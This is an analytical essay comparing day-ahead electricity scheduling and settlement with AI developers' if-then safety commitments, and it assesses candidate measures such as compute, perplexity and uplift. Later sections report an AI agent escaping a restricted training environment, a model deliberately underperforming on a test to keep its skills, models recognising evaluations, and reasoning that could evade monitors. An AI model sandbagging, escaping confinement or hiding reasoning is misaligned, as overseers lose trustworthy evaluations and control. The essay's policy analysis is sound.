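# Day-ahead electricity scheduling as a model for AI commitments made before outcomes are known

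## How day-ahead electricity schedules work, and what AI developers promise in advance

A day-ahead electricity schedule is the output that a power producer commits to deliver in each period of the following day. Producers make these commitments in auctions that close the day before delivery, when nobody knows exactly how hard the wind will blow, how much power customers will use or which machines will break. Meters then record what each producer delivers, and the market operator pays or charges the producer for any difference from the schedule.

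Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also make commitments before they know the outcome. A dozen companies have published policies on severe risks from future models, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most of these policies name dangerous abilities, describe the protections they require and state when the company would hold a model back. Whether electricity scheduling could serve as a pattern for these commitments depends on how well the two match at each step, from forecast to final bill.

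Electricity has a much longer record of advance commitments than AI does. According to the IEA's *Electricity Market Design* (2025), Europe's day-ahead market processes more than 400,000 bids every hour. The markets the agency studied in Europe, the United States, Australia and Japan supplied power securely more than 99.9% of the time over five years. That reliability also depends on spare plants and engineering rules, so it only partly reflects producers keeping their promises.

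### One delivery day

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C. The owner of a wind farm there starts the day with a forecast. Wind output depends on the weather, and an operator can control it at will only by curtailing the farm, which means instructing it to generate less than it could. Even if the owner knew the exact wind speed, output could still vary widely. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, plotted hourly measurements from a 21-megawatt Danish wind farm and found that output ranged from 6 to 15 megawatts at a wind speed of 10 metres per second. He argues for probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes with their probabilities, even where the user receives a single number.

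The owner turns the forecast into an offer, which sets a quantity for each hour of the next day and the price at which the farm will supply it. Under PJM's market manual (2025), offers close at 11:00 on the day before delivery. Some producers may choose whether to make an offer, but those that have sold PJM a commitment to be available must make one. A wind or solar farm with such a commitment must offer at least its hourly forecast. If the owner has several forecasts at different confidence levels, it must use the one closest to the median, the value that output has an even chance of exceeding. These rules stop a farm from promising far less than it expects to produce.

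Next the operator clears the market. Its software searches for the cheapest mix of offers that covers demand and keeps some capacity in reserve, without overloading any power line. It also calculates a price at each location, based on the cost of supplying one more unit of energy there. *Energy Markets*, a public guide from the US federal regulator, FERC, explains that these prices differ partly because some lines are too full to carry more power. PJM posts the results by 13:30. New York's operator, NYISO, has an earlier timetable, with bids due by 5 a.m. and schedules posted by 11 a.m. (*Day-Ahead Markets and Schedules*, 2025).

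Operators schedule power plants a day early because some can't start or stop quickly. *What is a Multi-Settlement Electricity Market?*, by the market-monitoring firm Potomac Economics, notes that some plants need eight hours or more to get ready, and some must keep running for a minimum time once they start. An operator that waited until the hour of need could use only plants already running or expensive ones that start quickly.

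Each producer now has a schedule, and PJM describes the hourly quantities and prices as "binding financial commitments". Plant owners can still revise their offers until 14:15, and again from 18:30 until 65 minutes before each operating hour. These revisions affect how PJM uses a plant in real time, but they don't change the quantity the owner sold a day ahead.

In European markets, by contrast, a producer that sees its forecast going wrong can buy or sell the difference in an intraday market until gate closure, when schedules become final. A chart in Agora Energiewende's *Central and self-dispatch markets* (2026) puts gate closure between 5 and 60 minutes before delivery. In the Irish market, according to its operator SEMO, a participant that cannot keep to its trades is then exposed to the imbalance price.

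*Enhancing intraday price signals in US ISO markets* (Herrero et al., 2015) favors intraday prices because they give renewable generators a reason to correct forecast errors as soon as they find them. US markets settle every deviation at the same real-time price, however early the producer knew about it. That criticism deserves attention from anyone who wants early warning of a missed promise, in electricity or elsewhere.

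During delivery, PJM recalculates the cheapest safe way to run its plants every few minutes. If a line nears its flow limit, a dispatcher uses more expensive plants in better locations and holds cheaper ones back. Meters record output in five-minute intervals. The deviation, also called the imbalance, is metered output minus scheduled output. Settlement is the later calculation of who owes what.

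### What a missed schedule costs

Suppose a producer sells 100 megawatt-hours a day ahead at $40 each but delivers only 90, and the real-time price turns out to be $60. US markets settle this in two steps, so economists call the arrangement a two-settlement system.

In New York, the first settlement is the day-ahead price times the scheduled quantity, whatever happens later: 100 × $40 = $4,000. The second, under NYISO's *Real-Time Market Settlements*, is the real-time price times the deviation from the schedule: (90 − 100) × $60 = −$600. The producer keeps $3,400.

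Written generally, with *Q* for the scheduled quantity, *q* for the delivered quantity, *D* for the day-ahead price and *R* for the real-time price:

revenue = *D* × *Q* + *R* × (*q* − *Q*)

The same formula covers other outcomes for a producer that scheduled 100 megawatt-hours at $40.

| Real-time price | Delivered | First settlement | Second settlement | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 90 MWh | $4,000 | −$600 | $3,400 |
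| $60 | 100 MWh | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $60 | 110 MWh | $4,000 | +$600 | $4,600 |
| $30 | 90 MWh | $4,000 | −$300 | $3,700 |
| $30 | 0 MWh | $4,000 | −$3,000 | $1,000 |

The producer in the row with 110 megawatt-hours delivered might not be paid for all of its surplus, because New York generally pays for surplus energy only up to the amount that the operator scheduled in real time, plus an allowance.

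The $600 in the first row is the price of replacement power and includes no fine. The producer had received $400 for the ten megawatt-hours it failed to deliver, so the shortfall left it $200 worse off than if it had scheduled 90 from the start. At a real-time price of $30, the same shortfall would have left it $100 better off. So a missed schedule can be profitable, and the charge does not indicate whether the producer was careless.

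The formula also means that once the schedule is fixed, each extra megawatt-hour delivered adds *R* to revenue, whether the producer promised 50 or 100. The promise shifts the risk of price changes, but the incentive to produce comes from the real-time price.

The last row shows why a market might let producers depart from their schedules. In this example, a gas plant's fuel costs $35 per megawatt-hour. If the plant runs as promised, its owner spends $3,500 on fuel and keeps $500. If it stays off, the owner pays $3,000 for replacement power and keeps $1,000. Other plants can supply the energy for $30 per megawatt-hour, so keeping the plant off is cheaper for the system as well as for the owner.

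PJM's rules explicitly allow this choice. An owner who doesn't want to run a scheduled plant contacts PJM, which checks whether the grid needs the plant. If it doesn't, the owner may leave the plant off; if it does, the owner may still refuse to run it, but PJM records a forced outage. Either way, the owner pays the deviation charges and a share of reserve costs. In most markets of this type, then, a schedule is a financial promise that a producer may depart from by paying.

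Imbalances generally settle at a worse price than day-ahead trades, according to *Optimal day-ahead orders using stochastic programming and noise-driven RNNs* (2019). The financial consequences can also depend on the reason for the deviation. A New York producer that cuts its output because the operator told it to for grid security may qualify for a payment that protects its day-ahead profit.

### What AI developers promise

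The best-known AI counterpart is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place, or to delay its work, if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

His main example concerns weapons advice. The "if" is a tripwire capability, which a model has when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer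 that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Karnofsky adds that a developer can leave a margin for error by acting when a model does well on practical tests. These tests are usually easier than the real task, so a model that does well on them may be getting close to the tripwire but may not have crossed it yet.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because it requires little until the condition is met. Unlike a power producer, who has to schedule a quantity for a particular hour, an AI developer can make an if-then commitment without predicting anything.

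Companies usually publish such commitments in a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that sets out the developer's thresholds and safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, nine included capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The comparison dates from December 2025, and companies change these documents, as Anthropic has since done.

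The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but the law now requires some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a framework or face a fine. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. US federal policy was less settled in mid-2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI proposed a federal framework, and a bipartisan draft bill appeared in Congress.

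### Forecasts, limits and safeguards

AI developers' promises combine kinds of statements that electricity markets keep separate. The weapons example contains three: a forecast of what a model will do, a limit the developer will not exceed, and a safeguard the developer will put in place.

Karnofsky suggests that a company could predict when its models will reach the tripwire and plan its security work to be ready by then. Such a prediction resembles a day-ahead schedule because it states an expected result for a stated period, and the actual result can come in above or below it. To be a full schedule, it would also need a date after which the developer could not revise it, an agreed way to measure the result, and a price for any difference between the prediction and the result.

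The comparison is closest for wind power. A developer cannot choose exactly how capable a model will be before training it, just as a wind farm operator cannot choose the weather. But it can release less than it has built, much as the operator can curtail output. The two-settlement formula applies the same price to a shortfall and a surplus. A scheme meant to reduce danger would probably have to treat them differently, because a model that falls short of its forecast disappoints customers and investors, while one that exceeds it may arrive before the safeguards are ready.

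A declared limit is a level that a developer says in advance its model or deployment will not exceed. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. This resembles the physical limit of a power line. PJM's dispatchers adjust plants' output to keep flows within line limits, even when that means passing over cheaper power. PJM's software uses a penalty price when no cheaper change can relieve a line. The penalty helps set market prices but doesn't give any producer a right to overload the line.

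If a developer could exceed a declared limit by paying a known charge, the limit would in effect be a fee schedule. That might be acceptable for a missed forecast, but it is much harder to defend when exceeding the limit would harm other people in ways that no payment could undo.

**Safeguards.** When a developer promises to secure a model's weights or block dangerous requests, it has more direct control over the work. Testers can examine these protections before release, for example by trying to break through them. The nearest electrical equivalent is protective equipment, which an inspector can check before anyone turns on the power.

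A developer can keep one of these promises and break another. Suppose it forecasts that a dangerous capability will appear in two years and promises to have safeguards ready by then. The capability appears after one year, when the safeguards are half finished, and the developer holds the model back. Its forecast was wrong, but it respected its limit, and it hasn't yet broken its promise about safeguards because it still has a year to finish them. A single verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant" would leave out most of this.

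### Earlier comparisons between electricity and AI governance

Several writers have looked to electricity for lessons about governing AI, but none of the proposals described here models developers' commitments on day-ahead scheduling, with its advance declarations, metering and settlement.

The closest proposal is Christopher Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published by CEPA, which recommends copying the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The federal regulator approves those standards and can request new ones. Covino thinks AI companies and Republican lawmakers might accept this more readily than a new government agency. He concedes that safety advocates would have valid worries about self-policing, lax standards and industry capture of the regulator. His proposal is about who should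 write and enforce binding rules, so it is more useful for limits and safeguards than for forecasts.

*The Old AI*, a 2022 forum post, draws on the early history of electricity regulation. Its two authors had spent about two weeks on the subject and warned readers to expect mistakes. The post notes that households accept a meter that records their electricity use and a fuse box that caps the current they can draw, and it suggests this as a precedent for monitoring the computing power used in AI. It also describes how New York fire insurers published an early electrical safety code in 1881 and how insurers charged less for buildings that followed such codes. Those lower charges put a price on safety, but they were based on a building's wiring and not on a forecast.

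A 2026 essay in *Resources* applies four lessons from energy and climate policy to AI: act on small risks of catastrophe, give local communities a share of the benefits, save some of the profits in a public fund, and plan for workers who lose their jobs. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* proposes using energy regulation to influence AI directly. Before getting a grid connection, for instance, large data centres might have to disclose whether they will train advanced models.

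Most research connecting AI with day-ahead markets addresses questions other than AI developers' commitments. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *A Power-Trajectory Framework for Data Center Participation in Day-Ahead Markets*, study data centres as buyers of power and show that fixed-block schedules can create imbalances by leaving out predictable changes in demand within each block. *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets* (2026) covers oversight of AI systems that trade electricity, including audit records and human-set controls that can override a trade.

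The step-by-step comparison between electricity schedules and AI commitments is therefore original analysis. It can draw on decades of experience with electricity markets, but no AI developer has yet tried the combined arrangement.

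## Choosing what to promise and how it will be measured

Settlement works only if both sides accept the meter reading. In electricity they nearly always do.

A megawatt-hour is the energy that a one-megawatt supply delivers in an hour, or 3.6 billion joules. It is the same amount whether it comes from a wind farm or a gas plant, and the gap between 90 and 100 megawatt-hours equals the gap between 10 and 20. Grid companies or licensed agents test and seal the meters, so a producer can't easily adjust one without leaving a trace. The meter error is small, and everyone knows its size in advance. ANSI C12.20, the American standard for high-accuracy billing meters, defines classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent. In the earlier example of a $600 shortfall, a 0.2 percent error in the reading would change the bill by about $11. The meter also takes a reading in every settlement period, so nobody has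 to guess what happened between inspections.

Electricity has another advantage that is harder to copy. The meter records the product customers pay for, so a producer that tampered with it to show less output would lose revenue. But a developer that has promised to stay under a limit gains from a low reading. No instrument records danger directly, so any quantity a developer promises will only be a proxy for the harm people want to prevent.

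The quantity promised in an AI commitment should be easy to settle, with a common unit, a measuring instrument outside the developer's control, a known margin of error and a reading for every period. It should also rise and fall with the risk of harm.

### Six quantities a developer could promise

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, seems most like a megawatt-hour. Developers count it in floating-point operations, and an outsider with access to the records can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. If the developer rents its chips, the outsider can also check the estimate against the cloud company's bills. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models.

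Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. The Chinese news outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Anthropic has called since June for a threshold ten times lower. A lower threshold would catch more models for a while, but as training methods improved, capable models would again fall below it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, stages of training also differ in how much capability they produce from the same compute, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

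Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, and anyone with the questions and the model can repeat the test. But a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

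Scores also lack a proper unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability. This matters for settlement because if a developer forecasts a score of 80 and its model gets 85, the model clearly did better than forecast, but nobody can say whether five points is a large deviation.

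The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to solve both problems by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Anthropic has its own version, which covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. An outsider could not check Anthropic's scores without its help.

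Task length has a more intuitive unit. METR times human professionals on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. The margin of error is large: METR's August 2025 estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. The method also needs longer tasks as models improve. By 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview reliably, according to *The benchmarks have blinked first*, an anonymous news digest from tokenfeed.

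Uplift to a novice comes closest to the danger in Karnofsky's weapons example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes measuring it by having novices attempt the core steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often they succeed. Small studies measure uplift very imprecisely. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the result is consistent with both a doubling of success and no effect. Such a study also takes a long time and produces one measurement per model.

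The type of access is much easier to verify. A developer can keep a model internal, offer it to vetted customers, sell it to the public or release its weights, and outsiders can see most of these choices. The number of users is harder to verify, because the developer holds the logs and one person may have several accounts. Once the developer has released the weights, nobody can count the users.

Access limits don't measure what happens inside the company. In November 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. A limit on public users would have counted zero users for it, even if the model was speeding up the company's own AI research.

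The last candidate is the rate of a bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user or bypassing a security control. A developer could sample real use every day to get something like a meter reading for each period, but rare behaviours need very large samples. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and finds no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no misbehaviour. Someone also has to define what counts as misbehaviour.

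### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's request for common measures of AI progress and shared rules on when development should slow or stop. Two months later, the company's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In his view, developers should track improvements in prediction because most of their work harnesses an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data.

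Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take a text of *N* tokens, and let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (with *n* = *N*) be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of log-perplexity

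Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The model's log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so its average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and a model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

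Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", and lower values are better. They call it "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports Pachocki's account that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and his expectation of further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

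*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR's Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

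Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

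They also argue that shared limits would protect cautious companies from falling behind. In September an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment at OpenAI. OpenAI responded by pausing the training and testing of its strongest models and, according to Constantin, says the pause hurt its competitive position. The proposal has a unit for the limits, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Day-ahead electricity scheduling covers these with a scheduled quantity, metering and a settlement rule.

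Perplexity has strengths as a unit. It reduces broad ability to one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so a limit on perplexity could take effect before the stage that may produce risky behaviour.

Comparing companies is harder because their models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a second model divides the four-token text above into only two tokens but predicts the whole text equally well, giving it the same probability of 1/64. Its log-perplexity is twice as high, at 2.08, and its perplexity is 8 instead of 2.83. O’Shei (2026) makes this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* and adds that the choice of text also changes the result. Both problems look fixable.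 Testers could calculate the average per character instead of per token, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one test dataset for all the leading companies.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and explained why he would not use loss alone as a limit. He shares OpenAI's aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

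The table compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the loss figures can only be compared within a company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
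| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own figures include a smaller reversal, in which the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Over several years, capability has clearly risen as loss has fallen, but the relationship is much looser between models of similar loss,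 which are the ones a limit has to separate.

His second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. As 机器之心 describes the argument, a developer could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals or use a kind of model that doesn't predict the next token. Any of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a bad figure would do the developer almost no harm. To get a worse score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

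Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer who builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

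The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A company could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on rewarded tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of task environments for reinforcement learning, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want.

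Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four models that went through later training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be part of why it behaved better.

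OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models may do more of their reasoning internally, where monitors that read written reasoning can't detect it. Kaplan accepts that models can do more without written reasoning as loss falls, but he expects the monitoring models to improve too. Nobody has published evidence showing which risk is larger.

Larsen and colleagues would still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they think an imperfect standard could improve over time. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If the limit were then loosened, or a company chose to break it, capabilities could jump.

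Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much weight as the usual performance measures.

Both companies have also committed to hosting independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They are the closest equivalent in the exchange to a sealed meter, although they would depend on the developer for access.

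### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A meter can err in either direction, but a capability test is much more likely to read too low than too high. If a model completes a task, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out. (Scores can also come out too high, for example when a model has seen the questions in training.)

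A model's test score can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which differed in the quality of the tools, prompts and surrounding software. For the start of 2026, it predicted a 54% success rate on a set of software engineering problems with low elicitation and 87% for the best systems. With a limit of 70%, whether a developer complied could depend on how much effort the tester put into elicitation.

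Later improvements can also make a test result out of date, because a test before release covers only the model as it was that day. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss but differ by 10.5 points in capability, and no test of the earlier model could have measured what further training would add. Users can also improve a model by connecting it to new software or, if they have the weights, by training it themselves.

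Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. That model is now old, but the results for Fable 5.2 suggest the problem persists.

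A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document stating that high scores in arithmetic would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The model got 34% of the problems right, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The researchers built this situation deliberately, so it doesn't reveal how often models do this in ordinary tests. It does show that a low score can be misleading even when the developer reports it honestly. (Deliberate misreporting by companies is a separate problem.)

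A result above a declared limit is strong evidence of a breach, but a result below it doesn't settle whether the limit was breached. Companies, however, need evidence that their models are within the limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on their risk, and warns that few benchmarks are still hard enough to provide those bounds. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder real task, but that argument stops working once models pass all the easy tests. Open Philanthropy has concluded that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role that if-then commitments give them.

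### Ease of settlement and closeness to harm

The rankings below are judgements based on this evidence, and neighbouring places could easily swap. A rank of 1 is best.

| Quantity | Ease of settlement | Closeness to harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of access | 1 | 4 | Misses internal use |
| Training compute | 2 | 7 | Better methods need less of it |
| Perplexity | 3 | 6 | Misses reinforcement learning |
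| Benchmark scores | 4 | 5 | Have no true unit and hit a ceiling |
| Rate of a bad behaviour | 5 | 2 | Depends on definitions and realistic tests |
| Task length | 6 | 3 | Has a wide error and needs ever longer tasks |
| Uplift to a novice | 7 | 1 | Needs slow, costly human studies |

The two orders are nearly opposite. An auditor could check a promise about training compute from chip records, but a company could keep that promise and still build a dangerous model. A promise about novice uplift addresses the danger itself, but the company and its critics could disagree about whether the same small study showed that the model had exceeded the limit. Even with a shared dataset and good auditors, perplexity would measure only the first stage of training.

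Access is a better thing to promise than the other easily settled quantities because it is part of how harm happens. A stranger can't misuse a model that only its developer can run, unless someone steals it. Access also changes only when the developer changes it, whereas a capability can emerge unexpectedly during training.

A developer could therefore use a quantity that tracks harm to decide what it may do, and promise a quantity that is easy to check. For example, it could promise to offer a model only to vetted laboratories until an uplift study of an agreed size finds no significant danger. Outsiders could check access every day, and the developer would need the slow, disputable study only when it wanted to widen access. Grid engineers already work this way. They study how much current a power line can safely carry and set a limit, and operators then monitor the flow.

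## Forecasting the outcome and choosing the level to promise

A wind farm owner has to choose how many megawatt-hours to promise for each hour of the next day. The choice depends on the owner's wind forecast and on what the market charges for delivering more or less than promised. Two owners with the same forecast will promise different amounts if their markets charge differently, and in some markets the most profitable promise is far from what the owner expects to deliver.

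### From a weather forecast to a range of outcomes

In the Nordic market that Pinson uses as his example, offers close 12 hours before the delivery day begins, so the owner needs forecasts for 13 to 37 hours ahead. For the next hour or two, a simple model that extends the farm's latest readings is hard to beat. Those readings help little a day ahead, so the owner depends mostly on weather models.

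The forecaster first converts wind speed into power. In ideal conditions, each turbine at the Danish farm mentioned earlier produces nothing below 4 metres per second. Its output climbs steeply until the wind reaches 16 metres per second, stays at 600 kilowatts up to 25, and then drops to zero because the turbine shuts down for safety. The shape of this power curve affects how uncertain the forecast is. Mistaking a wind of 18 metres per second for one of 20 doesn't change the predicted output, but an error of the same size at 10 metres per second changes it a lot.

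The forecaster now has a single figure, say 100 megawatt-hours for one hour of tomorrow afternoon, and can turn it into a distribution by looking at forecast errors from past days with similar conditions. If output fell at least 20 megawatt-hours short of the forecast on a quarter of those days, the 25th percentile for tomorrow is 80. The same method gives the other percentiles. Forecasters can also start from an ensemble, which is a set of weather forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or their physics, and convert each one into a forecast of power output.

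Both methods have weaknesses. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, note that ensembles are often biased and tend to understate uncertainty, so an owner who uses them uncorrected will see outcomes outside the forecast range more often than expected. Extreme percentiles are hard to estimate because few past observations fall there. Even years of hourly records provide little evidence about the worst hour in a thousand, and Pinson warns that estimates below the 5th percentile or above the 95th may be poor.

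### Scoring a forecast

One result can't prove a probabilistic forecast wrong. An owner who gives a 25% chance of output below 80 megawatt-hours, and then delivers 70, may have been right about the odds. Scoring therefore requires many forecasts.

The basic check is calibration. For example, output should fall below the farm's 25th-percentile forecasts about a quarter of the time. An owner could pass this check by giving the same range every day, taken from the farm's long-run record, but that range would contain no information specific to tomorrow. A good forecast also has to be sharp, with ranges as narrow as they can be while staying calibrated.

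Pinball loss takes account of both. Let *τ* be the level of the quantile (0.25 for the 25th percentile), *v* the forecast of that quantile and *y* the outcome:

loss = *τ* × (*y* − *v*) if the outcome is at or above the forecast

loss = (1 − *τ*) × (*v* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

With a 25th-percentile forecast of 80, an output of 100 gives a loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5, and an output of 60 gives a loss of 0.75 × 20 = 15. A lower loss is better. The uneven weights give the forecaster a reason to state the true 25th percentile. At that value, output is above the forecast three times as often as below it, and each megawatt-hour below adds three times as much to the loss as each one above, so moving the forecast in either direction raises the average loss.

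A forecast that scores better doesn't necessarily earn its user more money. In 2013 Pinson thought it unclear how much users gained from better forecasts, especially if they used them badly. Wen and Pinson have since tested this on data from New York, with wind producers making a joint offer. Correcting the producers' forecasts and making them consistent with one another improved the scores and raised the group's profits.

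### The best offer when surpluses and shortfalls have different prices

Some markets apply two prices to deviations. A producer with a surplus sells it for less than the day-ahead price, and a producer with a shortfall buys replacement power for more. This two-price settlement differs from the similarly named American two-settlement system from the first section, which has two rounds of payment and uses a single price in the second round for deviations in both directions.

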